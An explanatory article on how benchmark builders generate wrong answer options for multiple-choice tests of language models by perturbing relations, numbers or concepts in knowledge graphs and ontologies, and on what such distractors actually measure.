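# Adversarial distractors made by perturbing relations: how they are generated and what they measure

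## Distractors, reasoning paths and two meanings of discrimination

An adversarial distractor is a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question, designed to be hard to tell from the right one. Builders of tests for large language models often make distractors by perturbing a correct fact or chain of facts, which means changing one link. They invert a relation, alter a number, or replace a concept with a closely related one. The edited answer shares nearly everything with the correct one and is false at a single point, so a model should need to know that point to choose correctly. But editing can leave traces, and a model that picks up on them can find the correct answer without that knowledge.

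### The parts of an item and the chance rate

A multiple-choice item has a stem, which is the question part, and a list of options. The option that counts as correct is the key, and the wrong options are distractors. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (Balepur, Rudinger and Boyd-Graber, 2025) describes distractors as plausible-sounding wrong choices that test misunderstandings.

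The plausibility of the distractors also affects how often a guess succeeds. A blind guess among k options is correct with probability 1/k, the chance rate, which is 25% for four options and 10% for ten. This assumes that guessers might choose any of the options. As Benedetto, Taslimipoor and Buttery point out in *A Survey on Automated Distractor Evaluation in Multiple-Choice Tasks*, an obviously wrong option never gets chosen. If a four-option item has two such options, a guess has a 50% chance of being correct.

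The standard correction for guessing assumes that a test-taker knows a fraction c of the answers and guesses blindly among the k options on the rest. The expected score is then p = c + (1 − c)/k, which gives c = (p − 1/k)/(1 − 1/k). With four options, a score of 50% corresponds to knowing a third of the answers. But a test-taker who knows none of the answers and can always rule out two of the three distractors also scores 50% on average.

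Language models earn some of their multiple-choice credit by ruling out weak distractors. In *Your Benchmark Is Not Saturated*, Eltahir, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) pooled the options from several questions about the same passage and asked models to match each question to its answer. Ruling out a question's own distractors no longer helps much in this format, because the answers to the other questions are also on the list. On QuALITY, a reading test with long passages, the strongest model lost 3 percentage points of accuracy and the weakest lost 24. The longer list alone does not explain the loss, since every text model did at least as well as under ordinary multiple choice when the researchers filled a pool of the same size with answers from unrelated groups. An ordinary score therefore reflects both recognising the correct answer and discarding weak distractors, in proportions that differ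 between models.

### From school tests to language models

Frederick Kelly devised the multiple-choice format in 1914 for the Kansas Silent Reading Test, as a quick measure of reading comprehension. In 1917 the psychologist Robert Yerkes and his colleagues used it on a large scale in the Army Alpha, a test for US military recruits. Marking by hand limited the format's use until Benjamin Wood and Reynold Johnson worked with IBM on automatic scoring. The format then spread through schools and college admissions.

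Computer scientists at first borrowed items from human exams and later wrote their own, such as MCTest (2013), whose questions were about short works of fiction. Early language models usually scored each option separately. According to Balepur and colleagues, Robinson and Wingate showed in 2023 that a tester could put the question and all the options into one prompt, much as a human candidate sees them. This lets a model compare the options before it answers, which separate scoring did not. Using a single prompt soon became standard practice. By Balepur and colleagues' count, 71% of the tasks that OpenAI reported for GPT-4 were multiple choice.

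Many of these tests now leave little room for higher scores. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) call a benchmark saturated when its best models are statistically indistinguishable and score close to the highest result anyone has reached. They found high or very high saturation in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. Their index mainly tracks how tightly the top five scores cluster, so a benchmark can rate as saturated well short of full marks. The top scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 graduate-level science questions, are close to full marks. On September 1, 2026, the top three in Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026) were 95.45%, 95.20% and 94.70%, a spread of less than two questions. Vals AI, an evaluation company, no longer runs the test on new models. Several models have passed 90% on MMLU, an older test that covers dozens of academic and professional subjects.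 The developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report an MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026), though they may have reasons other than saturation.

The common response is to write harder questions, but *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) argues that this takes so much time and money that new tests struggle to keep up with new models. Making the wrong answers harder to rule out is cheaper. MMLU-Pro, the successor to MMLU, went from four options to ten. The cost falls further if a program can write the distractors by taking correct statements from a database of facts and editing them to make them wrong. In *Ontology-Grounded, Reasoner-Verified Benchmarks for Evaluating LLM Reasoning in Scientific AI*, Vaidya, Grimm and colleagues (2026) produced 15,216 questions this way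 from a single catalogue of diseases, with no manual annotation.

### Triples, hops and reasoning paths

These databases store each fact as a triple, which consists of a subject, a relation and an object. A collection of triples forms a knowledge graph, in which the subjects and objects are points and the relations are labelled arrows between them. Wikidata, the free database that accompanies Wikipedia, is a large public example. Triples form a chain when the object of one is the subject of the next. A chain that leads from the question to the answer is a reasoning path, and each link in it is a hop.

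Jo and Choi (2026), in *HiddenPathQA*, a benchmark of 1,055 questions drawn from Wikidata, ask: "Betaxolol hydrochloride can treat which disease?" The key is arterial hypertension, or high blood pressure, and the path to it has three hops:

1. Betaxolol hydrochloride *physically interacts with* adrenoceptor β1, a protein that responds to adrenaline.
2. Adrenoceptor β1 is *encoded by* the gene ADRB1.
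3. ADRB1 has a *genetic association* with arterial hypertension.

The stem uses the single word "treat" for all three relations. Jo and Choi made this gap deliberately, keeping only questions whose wording does not reveal the path and discarding any for which Wikidata also has a direct link from the starting point to the answer.

The path works as a list of conditions. The answer must be a disease, the disease must have a genetic association with some gene, that gene must encode some protein, and betaxolol must interact with that protein. A wrong answer can meet most of these conditions. Multiple myeloma, a blood cancer, would fail only the last one. Wikidata links it to the gene CRBN, which encodes the protein cereblon, but the drug that interacts with cereblon is thalidomide. The gene ADRB1 lies on the correct path and connects properly to betaxolol, but anyone who reads the word "disease"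 in the stem can discard it without knowing any pharmacology. Westminster Abbey, the key to another question in the benchmark, would meet none of the conditions.

Jo and Choi built their own distractors from Wikidata entities of the same type as the answer that lay within three hops of it but did not satisfy the chain of relations. One distractor in the betaxolol item is keratosis follicularis, an inherited skin disease. Jo and Choi reason that only the chain of relations separates the correct answer from the distractors, so solving the question requires reasoning about relations. This is true within the graph, but a model may have read many times that betaxolol is a blood-pressure drug, in which case it can choose correctly without considering any receptor or gene.

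In other items the options are whole statements. Vaidya and colleagues work from ontologies, which are formal vocabularies that list the classes of things in a field and state in logic what holds of each class. One of their questions, from a materials science ontology, asks which option best describes a grain boundary, the surface in a metal where two crystals with different orientations meet. The key describes it as having exactly two members, each a crystal with some angle of misalignment. Each of the three distractors changes one part of this description. One gives a different number of members, another requires only at least one such member, and the third narrows "crystal" to "alloy crystal", one step down in the class hierarchy. The conditions all belong to a single description, so there is no chain to follow.

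### Fine discrimination and item discrimination

To reject the alloy-crystal option for the right reason, a model has to know that the definition covers crystals in general. Fine discrimination is this ability to tell the key from similar options by the content being tested. A criterion from research on vocabulary tests fits it well: *The Features of Plausible but Incorrect Options* (Ludewig, 2023) defines a distractor as plausible if test-takers can rule it out only by means relevant to the ability under test, and if it reflects a common misconception. A distractor that stands out through its length or phrasing fails this standard, however close its meaning is to the key's.

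Item discrimination is a statistical property. The *Glossary of Standardized Testing Terms* from ETS, an American testing company, describes it as how sharply an item separates generally strong test-takers from generally weak ones. It differs from difficulty. If only the best of twenty models solves one item and only the worst solves another, the two items are equally hard by success rate. The second item probably contains an error, which can be detected by measuring its discrimination.

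Because both properties are called "discrimination", evidence for one can be mistaken for evidence for the other. If every model in a comparison knows that a grain boundary has exactly two members, all of them answer correctly and the item does not separate them, even though each model made the distinction the item requires. A benchmark can become saturated in this way and still require fine distinctions. If instead the wording of the distractors gives them away, and stronger models are better at noticing this, the item separates strong models from weak ones very well without requiring any knowledge of crystals.

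Using the total score does not remove the problem. Testers commonly judge test-takers' strength by total score, so, as *Item Discrimination Indices* explains, an item discriminates to the extent that success on it goes with success on the whole test. If one program wrote all the distractors, the same giveaway may run through hundreds of items. The total score then partly measures skill at spotting that giveaway, and the items where spotting it helps most will seem to discriminate best.

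Vaidya and colleagues shift from one meaning towards the other. They tested six language models, which scored between 41.1% and 76.8% against a chance rate of 25%, and they conclude that the benchmarks are "challenging and discriminative". On the materials-science questions, the source of the grain-boundary item, scores ranged from 41.1% to 74.9%. After correction for guessing, these two scores correspond to knowing roughly 21% and 67% of the answers. This wide a spread shows that the benchmark ranks models. It doesn't show how well any single item separates them, and it gives even less information about how the models found the key. A model that recognised the definition and a model that noticed something odd about the three edited copies would both score above chance.

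Builders want a wrong choice to show that the model cannot make a particular distinction, and a right choice to show that it made the distinction. The central question about perturbed distractors is whether these two inferences hold, and they can fail for different reasons.

Jo and Choi's results already cast doubt on whether a correct answer shows that a model followed the intended reasoning. Without access to the graph, two models answered 64% to 69% of the original questions correctly. When Jo and Choi replaced the names of drugs, genes, people and other specific entities with meaningless codes, accuracy fell to between 23% and 26%. That is no better than always choosing option b, which was correct in 26% of items, so the models had relied on what they remembered about the names. This test cannot distinguish a model that remembered all three betaxolol facts from one that remembered only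 the pairing of drug and disease, because neither can use what it remembers once the names are replaced. Jo and Choi also tested systems that could search the graph. For questions these systems answered correctly, they compared the path each system had retrieved with the intended one, using an overlap score that reaches 100 for a perfect match. Average scores ranged from 32 to 78 depending on the system. Some of the mismatches may be legitimate alternative routes to the same answer, but a correct choice did not guarantee that the system had found the intended chain.

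Wrong choices are ambiguous too. A model that picks the alloy-crystal description may have wrongly learned that grain boundaries occur only between alloy crystals. It may have a position habit, a tendency to choose a particular slot, such as C, regardless of the options' content. Or it may have reasoned correctly about real alloys, whose grain boundaries do lie between alloy crystals, and missed the correct answer only because it depended on what the ontology states about grain boundaries in general.

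## Changing one relation, quantity or concept in the correct answer

The alloy-crystal option came from changing one word in a correct description. Programs can make edits like this in bulk from a correct statement and a list of possible replacements for each of its parts. It is harder to ensure that the edited statement is false. Some relations hold in both directions, some replacements are as true as the original, and the same edit can make one sentence false but leave another true.

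A program can edit a single triple in several ways. Given "a sword has a hilt as a part", it can reverse the direction to get "a hilt has a sword as a part", replace the relation ("a sword is made from a hilt"), or replace one of the two concepts ("a sword has a trigger as a part"). If the statement contains a number, the program can change that too.

### Reversing a relation

The inverse of a relation R, written R⁻¹, holds between x and y exactly when R holds between y and x. "Has part" and "part of" are inverses, and so are "parent of" and "child of". A program can therefore reverse a statement either by swapping the two things or by replacing the relation with its inverse. For example, the first method turns "a sword has a hilt as a part" into "a hilt has a sword as a part", and the second turns it into "a sword is part of a hilt", which makes the same false claim.

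Qi, Li and colleagues (2023), in *An Investigation of LLMs' Inefficacy in Understanding Converse Relations*, set two conditions for choosing which relations to reverse. The relation must be asymmetric, which rules out "neighbouring country", because if France is a neighbour of Spain, Spain is also a neighbour of France. The reversed statement must also make sense, which rules out "native language". A language cannot have a native language, so anyone who notices which of the two is a language can reject the reversal. Qi and colleagues picked 17 relations by hand and removed unsuitable triples, which left 1,240.

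Removing individual triples matters because many relations, such as "exports cars to", are neither symmetric nor asymmetric. Germany and France export cars to each other, but not every pair of countries does, so a program has to check each pair separately.

Cause and effect is a common target for reversal. *METER* (2026), a test of causal reasoning about short paragraphs, prompts a language model to write four distractors per question, one of which must reverse the direction of causation in the paragraph. *Programming with Data* (2026) lists "reversed causality" as a distractor type, along with a related error, the right steps in the wrong order. But causation often runs both ways, as when poor sleep worsens anxiety and anxiety worsens sleep. The reversed claim is still wrong if the stem asks what the paragraph establishes, because the paragraph supports only one direction, but both options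 are correct if the stem asks about the world.

The name of a relation can also be ambiguous about direction. *Analysis of Inverse Relation Directionality in Large Language Models* (Efeoglu and Paschke, 2026) tested five small open models on 5,457 sentences, asking how two people or things in each sentence were related. The options were the correct relation, its inverse and an unrelated relation. One sentence mentions the physicist Niels Bohr and his son Aage, and the question asks for the relation from Aage to Niels. The keyed answer is "child" and the inverse is "father". But "child" can mean that Aage is Niels's child or that Aage has Niels as a child. In one version of the test, each option includes a description from Wikidata. The description of "child" says that the subject has the object as a child, which would make Aage the parent. The supposed distractor, "father", is the better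 answer in that version because its description, "male parent of the subject", fits Niels.

This ambiguity may explain some very low scores. Efeoglu and Paschke used macro-F1, a measure that combines missed and mistaken labels and gives every relation equal weight. On one of their two sets of sentences, without descriptions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 0.9% with the stem in one direction and 2.7% with it in the other. Mistral-7B scored 2.3% and 2.0%. Guessing among three options would score far higher. A model that always read the labels in the opposite sense to the answer key would choose the inverse nearly every time and score close to zero in both directions, as these two did. Answers in an unexpected format could also cause such scores, and the results don't distinguish between the two explanations.

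Llama-3.1-8B scored 24.7% in one direction and 67.3% in the other, compared with 47.3% and 50.5% when descriptions were added. But across all five models, Efeoglu and Paschke found no statistically significant gain from adding descriptions when the sentences kept their original names. Options written as full sentences, such as "Aage is a child of Niels", would avoid the ambiguity.

Even when the direction is clear, a model can reject a reversal without reasoning about the relation. Qi and colleagues redefined familiar relations in the prompt, so that (x, has part, y) meant that y has a part called x, and asked models to choose the matching English sentence from two options. Every model did worse with the reversed definition than with the normal one, and GPT-4 scored well below the 50% expected by chance. Qi and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on patterns from their training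 data. The models date from 2023, but the concern applies to any reversed distractor on a well-known fact. A model may reject "a hilt has a sword as a part" because the two words appeared only in the other arrangement in its training data.

### Replacing the relation with an opposite or a near relation

A program can also keep both entities and change the relation between them. Ma, Qin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Worry About Quality*, damaged knowledge graphs this way to measure how well search systems cope with errors. Their program looks for certain phrases in a relation and replaces each with its paired phrase, so "Mary Shelley, mother of, Percy Florence Shelley" becomes "Mary Shelley, child of, Percy Florence Shelley". Other pairs are born/died, before/after, winner/loser, spouse/sibling and director/actor.

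The pairs in the list differ in how reliably swapping them makes a triple false. Swapping "mother" and "child" reverses the direction of a family tie, so the edited triple is false. Swapping "born" and "died" can leave a triple about a place true, since some people, such as Immanuel Kant in Königsberg, were born and died in the same place. The same swap is much safer with years, since few people in a knowledge graph died in the year of their birth. Swapping "director" and "actor" can also produce a true triple, since Orson Welles both directed *Citizen Kane* and starred in it. An occasional true replacement hardly matters when adding noise to a graph, but in a multiple-choice item it creates a second correct answer.

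Relations close in meaning to the original should make better distractors than opposites, because they are easier to confuse with it. But one of two similar relations often implies the other, so the distractor may also be true. Ma and colleagues have a separate edit that replaces a specific relation with a vague one. It turns "*Apollo 13*, nominated for, Academy Award for Best Picture" into "*Apollo 13*, associated with, Academy Award for Best Picture", which is still true. This edit is useful for making a graph less informative, but it doesn't produce the false statement that a distractor needs.

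Replacing "nominated for" with "won" gives a proper distractor, because *Braveheart* won that year. The opposite replacement never works, since every film that won was also nominated. A true statement always stays true when its relation is replaced with one that it implies. If the new relation instead implies the original, the new statement may or may not be true, so the program has to look up the answer for each case.

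Some evidence from image captions suggests that a false relation is harder to notice than a false object. Kargi, Uselis and Oh (2026), in *Half-Truths Break Similarity-Based Retrieval*, studied CLIP, a model that scores how well a text matches an image. They took a short correct description and added one false detail, such as "horse inside barn", changed from the true "horse near barn". CLIP should score the short description higher, but it did so in only 40.2% of cases when the false detail was an object or one of its attributes, and in 27.8% when it was a relation. Random scoring would give 50%. A false relation also adds a second object to the text, and if that object is in the picture, it could raise the score and make relations seem harder than they are on their own. CLIP also works differently from a language model that reads a list of options.

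In *Understanding ME?*, Wang, You and colleagues (2022) wrote questions about images and found near relations automatically by looking up replacements in ConceptNet, a graph of everyday concepts. For "the boy is in front of people", the lookup gave "behind", "direction" and "location", of which only "behind" is a usable relation. To avoid second correct answers, they then removed any distractor that a language model judged too close in meaning to the correct answer. This filter weakens the test of fine discrimination, because the false statements closest in meaning to the correct answer test it most.

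### Editing a definition in an ontology

The pipeline of Vaidya and colleagues starts from statements with more internal structure than a triple. Each one is an axiom of the form A ⊑ C, where A is a named class and C is a description built from other classes and relations. The symbol ⊑ means that everything in A also fits C. It does not mean that everything that fits C belongs to A. The grain-boundary axiom is:

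GrainBoundary ⊑ =2 memberOf.(Crystal ⊓ ∃hasRelationalQuality.AngleOfMisalignment)

In this expression, memberOf is a role, the ontology term for a relation. The class or description after the dot is the filler, which restricts what the role connects to. The restriction "=2" means "exactly two", ⊓ means "and", and ∃ means "at least one". The grain boundary must have the memberOf relation to exactly two crystals that each have some angle of misalignment.

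Vaidya and colleagues define eight perturbation operators, rules for changing one part of C. Four replace a filler class wherever it occurs in the description. The other four change a number or the kind of restriction, but only in the outermost restriction.

| Part changed | Replacement | Result for the grain boundary |
|---|---|---|
| Filler class | A sibling class, or a descendant of a sibling up to two levels down | Crystal becomes a class at the same level |
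| Filler class | Any ancestor | Crystal becomes a broader class |
| Filler class | Up to four direct children | Crystal becomes AlloyCrystal |
| Filler class | Up to six disjoint classes, which can share no members with it | Crystal becomes a class that excludes crystals |
| Number | One more or one fewer | Exactly three, or exactly one |
| Exact number | "At least one" | At least one |
| Minimum number | "At least one" | Does not apply |
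| "At least one" | "Exactly one" | Does not apply |

The last row does not apply because the only "at least one" in the axiom lies inside the filler. The sibling and disjoint replacement operators also skip any description that contains "only", as in "has only vegetable toppings". Vaidya and colleagues found that replacements in these descriptions gave options that a test-taker could reject from their form without knowing the subject.

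None of the eight operators changes a role. The general definition of an operator allows role changes, but the pipeline never replaces "member of" with another relation or with its inverse, "has member". It therefore tests whether a model knows what a class relates to and in what number, but not whether it knows how they are related. That is a large omission for a test of relational reasoning, though role edits would introduce the problems of direction and implication described above.

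The same edit can have different logical effects, depending on the restriction around it. If a class must have at least one crystal as a member, it must also have at least one member of any broader class, so replacing "crystal" with an ancestor gives a true statement. This doesn't follow if the class must have exactly two crystals as members, because it might also have a third member that belongs to the broader class but is not a crystal.

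Changing a number by one can also leave a true statement true, since "at least two" implies "at least one" and "at most two" implies "at most three". But "exactly two" contradicts both "exactly one" and "exactly three".

Vaidya and colleagues therefore use a reasoner, a program that works out what follows from an ontology, to sort the edited descriptions by their logical relation to the original. They keep four categories:

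- A contradiction cannot be true of the class. "Exactly three" is an example.
- A weakening is true of the class but looser than the original, such as "at least one".
- A non-entailed but satisfiable description neither follows from the ontology nor conflicts with it. The alloy-crystal option belongs here.
- An incomparable description is true of the class but concerns something else. An example would be that a grain boundary is part of a polycrystal, if the ontology implied this.

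They discard edits that are equivalent to the original and edits that are stricter than it but still true.

The categories test different things. To reject a contradiction, a test-taker must know that it is false. A weakening is true, since every grain boundary that meets the original description also meets the "at least one" version. It is the wrong option only because the stem asks which option *best* describes a grain boundary. A test-taker who knows nothing about crystals can work out that "exactly two" is more informative than "at least one".

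### From the formula to the question

A program called DeepOnto uses fixed rules to turn each description into rough English, which GPT-4.1 then rewrites. For the "at least one" option, DeepOnto produced "something that member of crystal that has some relational quality angle of misalignment". GPT-4.1 changed this to a grammatical phrase, beginning "something that has some member that is a crystal", in which that crystal has an angle of misalignment.

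GPT-4.1's rewording accidentally reversed the relation, which the pipeline never does on purpose. Taken literally, memberOf makes the grain boundary a member of something, while "has some member" means that it has members of its own. The instructions to GPT-4.1 included the formula to prevent changes of meaning. All four options in this item describe the grain boundary as having members, so the reversal does not reveal the key, but the English key no longer matches the axiom that is supposed to make it correct.

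A description usually has more possible distractors than the three places available, so the pipeline ranks them. It sorts by category first, in the order contradiction, weakening, non-entailed, incomparable. Within a category it sorts by similarity to the key, which Vaidya and colleagues compute by converting each English description into a list of numbers (an embedding) and taking the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

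sim(C, C′) = e(C) · e(C′) / (‖e(C)‖ ‖e(C′)‖)

A value of 1 means that the two lists point in the same direction. For the grain boundary, the three candidates most similar to the key each replaced "crystal" with a narrower class, and they scored 0.976, 0.966 and 0.954. The changed number scored 0.909 and "at least one" scored 0.856. Because category takes priority over similarity, the final item contains the changed number, the "at least one" option and only one of the narrower classes, even though all three narrower classes scored higher than the other two options.

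The worked example doesn't quite follow this rule. "Exactly three" and "exactly one" are both contradictions, so both should have entered the item before any other option, and the alloy-crystal option should have dropped out. Vaidya and colleagues list only one, perhaps because they applied a further rule for variety or simplified the example.

In the last stage, GPT-4.1 writes the stem and must avoid a list of words that appear in the options, such as "crystal", "exactly" and "alloy", so that the stem does not hint at the key. Its stem for the grain boundary mentions an evaluation of a metal's microstructure and asks "which of the following best describes a grain boundary?" The program then shuffles the four options. GPT-5.4 scores the item from 1 to 5 on clarity of the stem, relevance to the field and how faithfully the options express the formulas, and the pipeline keeps items that average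 at least 3.

### Yields, similarities and scores

Vaidya and colleagues ran the pipeline on a small teaching ontology about pizzas, a materials science ontology and the Human Disease Ontology.

| | Pizza | Materials | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Axioms available | 159 | 2,727 | 19,010 |
| Items produced | 112 | 2,491 | 15,216 |
| Mean similarity of distractors to the key | 0.922 | 0.810 | 0.906 |
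| Contradictions among the distractors | 43.5% | 1.2% | 1.9% |
| Weakenings | 35.1% | 36.8% | 52.3% |
| Non-entailed | 20.2% | 61.4% | 45.7% |
| Incomparable | 1.2% | 0.7% | 0.1% |

The method turned between 70% and 91% of the available axioms into items, but the mix of distractors depends on how much the ontology's builders wrote down. The pizza ontology declares many classes disjoint, which makes contradictions easy to derive. The disease ontology has over a hundred times as many classes but a third as many disjointness declarations, and most of its restrictions are "at least one" restrictions. More than half of its distractors are weakenings, which are true statements about the disease.

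The grain-boundary item is not typical of its set. Contradictions make up only 1.2% of the materials distractors, and this item's three distractors have an average similarity to the key of 0.914, well above the set's mean. Each similarity score compares one distractor with the key, so the scores don't establish the conclusion Vaidya and colleagues draw from them, that test-takers cannot reject the wrong options on surface form alone. A test-taker sees all four options together, and the key might still stand out as the option that the others resemble most.

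The prompt told the models to reply with a single letter. They scored as follows, in percent:

| Model | Pizza | Materials | Disease |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 46.4 | 45.7 | 54.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (32B distilled version) | 51.8 | 41.1 | 53.7 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B | 54.5 | 53.8 | 65.9 |
| Qwen-3.8-27B with reasoning on | 62.5 | 59.5 | 68.4 |
| GPT-4o | 67.0 | 54.3 | 58.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.6 | 64.2 | 66.1 |
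| GPT-5.6-sol | 76.8 | 74.9 | 75.3 |

Qwen-3.8-27B allows the cleanest comparison because it ran both with and without step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised its accuracy by 8.0 points on pizzas (nine questions), 5.7 on materials and 2.5 on diseases. Accuracy alone can't show whether reasoning helped the model compare the options' logic, for example by noticing that one option implies another, or helped it recall facts.

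GPT-5.6-sol, the strongest model, still missed about a quarter of the items on every ontology, including the one about pizzas, where simple ignorance of the subject seems an unlikely explanation. The model may have chosen descriptions that are true but looser, or that are accurate in the world but absent from the ontology, like the alloy crystals. Vaidya and colleagues present the four categories as a way to diagnose specific reasoning failures, and the pipeline records the category of every distractor. But they report only overall accuracy, not how often models chose distractors from each category, so the diagnostic use remains untested.

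### Replacing a concept with its neighbour

The filler operators are one version of a widely used method, which replaces the correct concept with a neighbouring one. CommonsenseQA, a 2019 test, took answer options from ConceptNet concepts that have the same relation to one starting concept. Class hierarchies are also a convenient source of distractors, but some of these may be correct answers. According to Vaidya and colleagues, OntoURL, a benchmark with 57,303 questions, uses siblings and ancestors of the answer as distractors without formally checking that they are wrong. If the question asks what kind of animal a poodle is and the key is "dog", the ancestor "mammal" is also correct. A sibling such as "cat" is safer, although siblings can overlap when a hierarchy doesn't declare them disjoint.

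Neighbours can also be chosen differently for each relation, as in *Probing Factual Knowledge Transfer with Training Data Interventions* (2026). For a country's capital, the wrong candidates include the country's largest other city, the capitals of neighbouring countries and cities with similar names. For the birthplace of an Iranian person, they are other major Iranian cities, so a model can't use the person's name to pick out the only Iranian city on the list. Each wrong candidate is a real place that Wikidata and Wikipedia show to be incorrect for that question.

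Different distractors test different knowledge. Suppose a question asks for the capital of Australia and the options are Canberra, Sydney and Wellington. A model can reject Wellington if it knows that the city isn't in Australia, but to reject Sydney it must know which Australian city is the capital. A model that knows only which of these cities are in Australia has a 50% chance of answering correctly, so a correct answer doesn't show that it knows the capital.

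A program can also choose distractors by rule from a graph of expert knowledge. *From Guidelines to Guarantees* (2025) uses a graph of clinical guidelines for childhood illness. If the answer is a medical condition, the pool of distractors is every other condition for the same age range. If the answer is a symptom, treatment or follow-up, the pool is every other item of that type that the graph links to any condition in that age range. The program then picks three distractors at random.

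This keeps every option relevant to a child of that age, but the formula removes only the keyed answer from the pool. If the guidelines give two treatments for a condition, the other stays in the pool and can appear as a "wrong" option. Removing everything that the graph links to the condition in the question would fix this. *Generating Multiple-Choice Knowledge Questions with Interpretable Difficulty Estimation using Knowledge Graphs* (2026) searches more widely, up to five links away from the answer, and validates the question and its distractors before saving them.

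HiddenPathQA also uses distractors that share the answer's type and lie within three hops of it but don't satisfy the chain of relations. Jo and Choi take the type from Wikidata's "instance of" and "subclass of" relations, so if the answer is a drug, the distractors are drugs too. They sample three of the matching entities, excluding the answer and any entity on a path with the same meaning as the correct one.

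Some of Jo and Choi's answers are whole sentences, and swapping one name in them would break the grammar. For these, they find the one entity that determines whether the sentence is true, such as "liberty" in a sentence about the effects of liberation. GPT-5 then writes three versions with other entities of the same type and adjusts the surrounding wording.

The fifth option is always "None", and it is correct in 13.7% of the items. For those items, the program fills the other four options with neighbours that fail the chain. These items are a useful safeguard because a model that picks the most plausible named option will get them wrong.

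Requiring distractors to match the answer's type does more to make them plausible than limiting the search to three hops. If the search can follow links backwards, any two diseases that Wikidata lists as instances of the same class are two hops apart, even if they have little in common medically. Keratosis follicularis, the skin disease in the betaxolol item, is the right type of answer but has no obvious connection to a blood-pressure drug.

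A distractor that is a closer neighbour of the correct answer can fail because it is also correct. Betaxolol eye drops treat glaucoma. If Wikidata lacks the links that connect the two, the rule could offer glaucoma as a distractor, because it does not satisfy the chain through the gene ADRB1. The question asks only which disease the drug can treat, so glaucoma would be correct. Jo and Choi reviewed the questions by hand to ensure that the distractors were clearly wrong, which could catch a case like this if the reviewer knew about the eye drops.

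Jo and Choi's rule also doesn't specify which hop in the chain a distractor must break. One wrong disease might have no link to any gene, while another might be linked to a gene whose protein betaxolol does not affect. The rule allows both, so a model's wrong choice doesn't show which hop it got wrong.

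## Building a wrong answer from a wrong reasoning path

Some builders start from a reasoning mistake rather than picking distractors by their place in a graph. A program writes out a wrong line of reasoning and uses its conclusion as the distractor. A test-taker who picks that option may have reasoned the same way.

### Changing one step and following the consequences

Chen, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *RxEval*, made wrong prescriptions this way from hospital records. A language model first explains, step by step, why a doctor ordered a drug for a patient. For example, one patient received the antibiotic levofloxacin because a lung scan suggested pneumonia. The patient's penicillin allergy ruled out penicillin and its relatives, and end-stage kidney disease required an adjusted dose.

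The model then ignores or alters a step in the reasoning and generates the answer that would suit the altered case. If the allergy is ignored, the natural choice is amoxicillin-clavulanate, a standard treatment that contains a penicillin, so that drug becomes a distractor. Single-edit operators change one part of the key, but here a small change in the reasoning leads to a different drug.

Chen and colleagues also require that only details in the patient's record can rule out a distractor. Nitrofurantoin, another antibiotic, fails this requirement because it doesn't treat pneumonia in anyone, so a model could reject it without reading the record. A doctor reviewed 95 of the finished distractors and judged 92 clearly inappropriate and three debatable.

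### Walking through a medical graph

A program can also find wrong paths in a knowledge graph. Yang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Clinical Multiple-Choice Questions Benchmarks with Knowledge Graph Guided Distractor Generation*, replaced only the distractors in existing medical questions. Their method, KGGDG, uses PrimeKG, a graph that combines 20 biomedical resources and has about four million relationships.

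First, the language model DeepSeek-V3 extracts the medical entities from the question and the answer. For example, one question describes a 72-year-old farmer with high blood pressure and obesity who takes two heart drugs. His doctor hears a murmur just after the second heart sound, and the question asks for another possible finding. The correct answer is a murmur over the femoral artery, in the thigh. The question yields eight entities, including hypertension, obesity, both drugs and the heart murmur, and the answer yields two, "femoral artery" and "murmur".

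The program then matches each entity to a node in the graph. It looks for a node with exactly the same name. If there is none, it compares embeddings and takes the most similar node s, provided the similarity passes a threshold:

ê = argmax cos(e, s), if cos(e, s) > 0.85

If no node passes, DeepSeek-V3 chooses from the ten most similar nodes or rejects them all. This gives a set of question nodes, V_Q, and a set of answer nodes, V_A.

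Next, the program computes a guidance vector z, which steers the search. It joins the question Q and the correct answer A into one text and applies the embedding model φ:

z = φ(Q ⊕ A)

The search starts from each question node and takes n steps. At each step the program looks up the neighbours of the current node, removes any that belong to V_A, and scores each remaining neighbour v by the cosine similarity between its embedding and the guidance vector:

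sim(v) = cos(φ(v), z)

It extends each path to the k neighbours with the highest scores, so the number of paths can grow to as many as kⁿ for each starting node. If k and n were both 3, the farmer's eight entities would give up to 8 × 27 = 216 paths. Yang and colleagues call this a beam search, but a standard beam search keeps a fixed number of paths in total.

Because z includes the correct answer, the search moves towards concepts that resemble the answer, while the exclusion rule keeps it from reaching the answer itself. The rule removes only the nodes that the program matched to the answer. If the graph has another node for the answer, under a different name or in a narrower form, that node will probably score very high and stay in the search.

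Each link in a KGGDG path is a fact from PrimeKG, so the path, unlike an edited triple, contains no false statement for a test-taker to identify. Its end point is wrong only if it fails to answer the question, which is hard to guarantee for some stems. For example, a path from "hypertension" might end at "headache", which is arguably another possible finding for the farmer, whose blood pressure is 177/108.

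Finally, DeepSeek-V3 receives the question, the answer and the set of paths R, along with an instruction P, and writes the new options O:

O = LLM(Q, A, R | P)

Yang and colleagues describe three requirements for a distractor: it must be incorrect, highly misleading and based on the supplied paths. However, their published prompt lets the model use the paths if they help and otherwise rely on its own medical knowledge. A distractor may therefore not be based on any path, and Yang and colleagues don't report how often that happens.

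### How much the graph adds

Yang and colleagues tested six models on six sets of medical questions, with three runs for each combination. They compared the original options, options that DeepSeek-V3 wrote without the graph, and the KGGDG options. DeepSeek-V3 itself scored as follows, in percent:

| Question set | Original options | Model-written, no graph | KGGDG |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedBullets | 70.21 | 56.62 | 59.59 |
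| MedQA | 85.04 | 65.18 | 70.03 |
| Lancet | 72.70 | 64.68 | 56.33 |
| MedMCQA | 76.88 | 68.64 | 66.15 |
| MedXpert | 21.73 | 37.59 | 30.09 |
| NEJM | 75.57 | 61.43 | 59.34 |
| Average | 67.02 | 59.02 | 56.92 |

All six models lost 10 to 12 points on average when KGGDG options replaced the originals. DeepSeek-V3 lost about as much as the others, even though it had written the new options.

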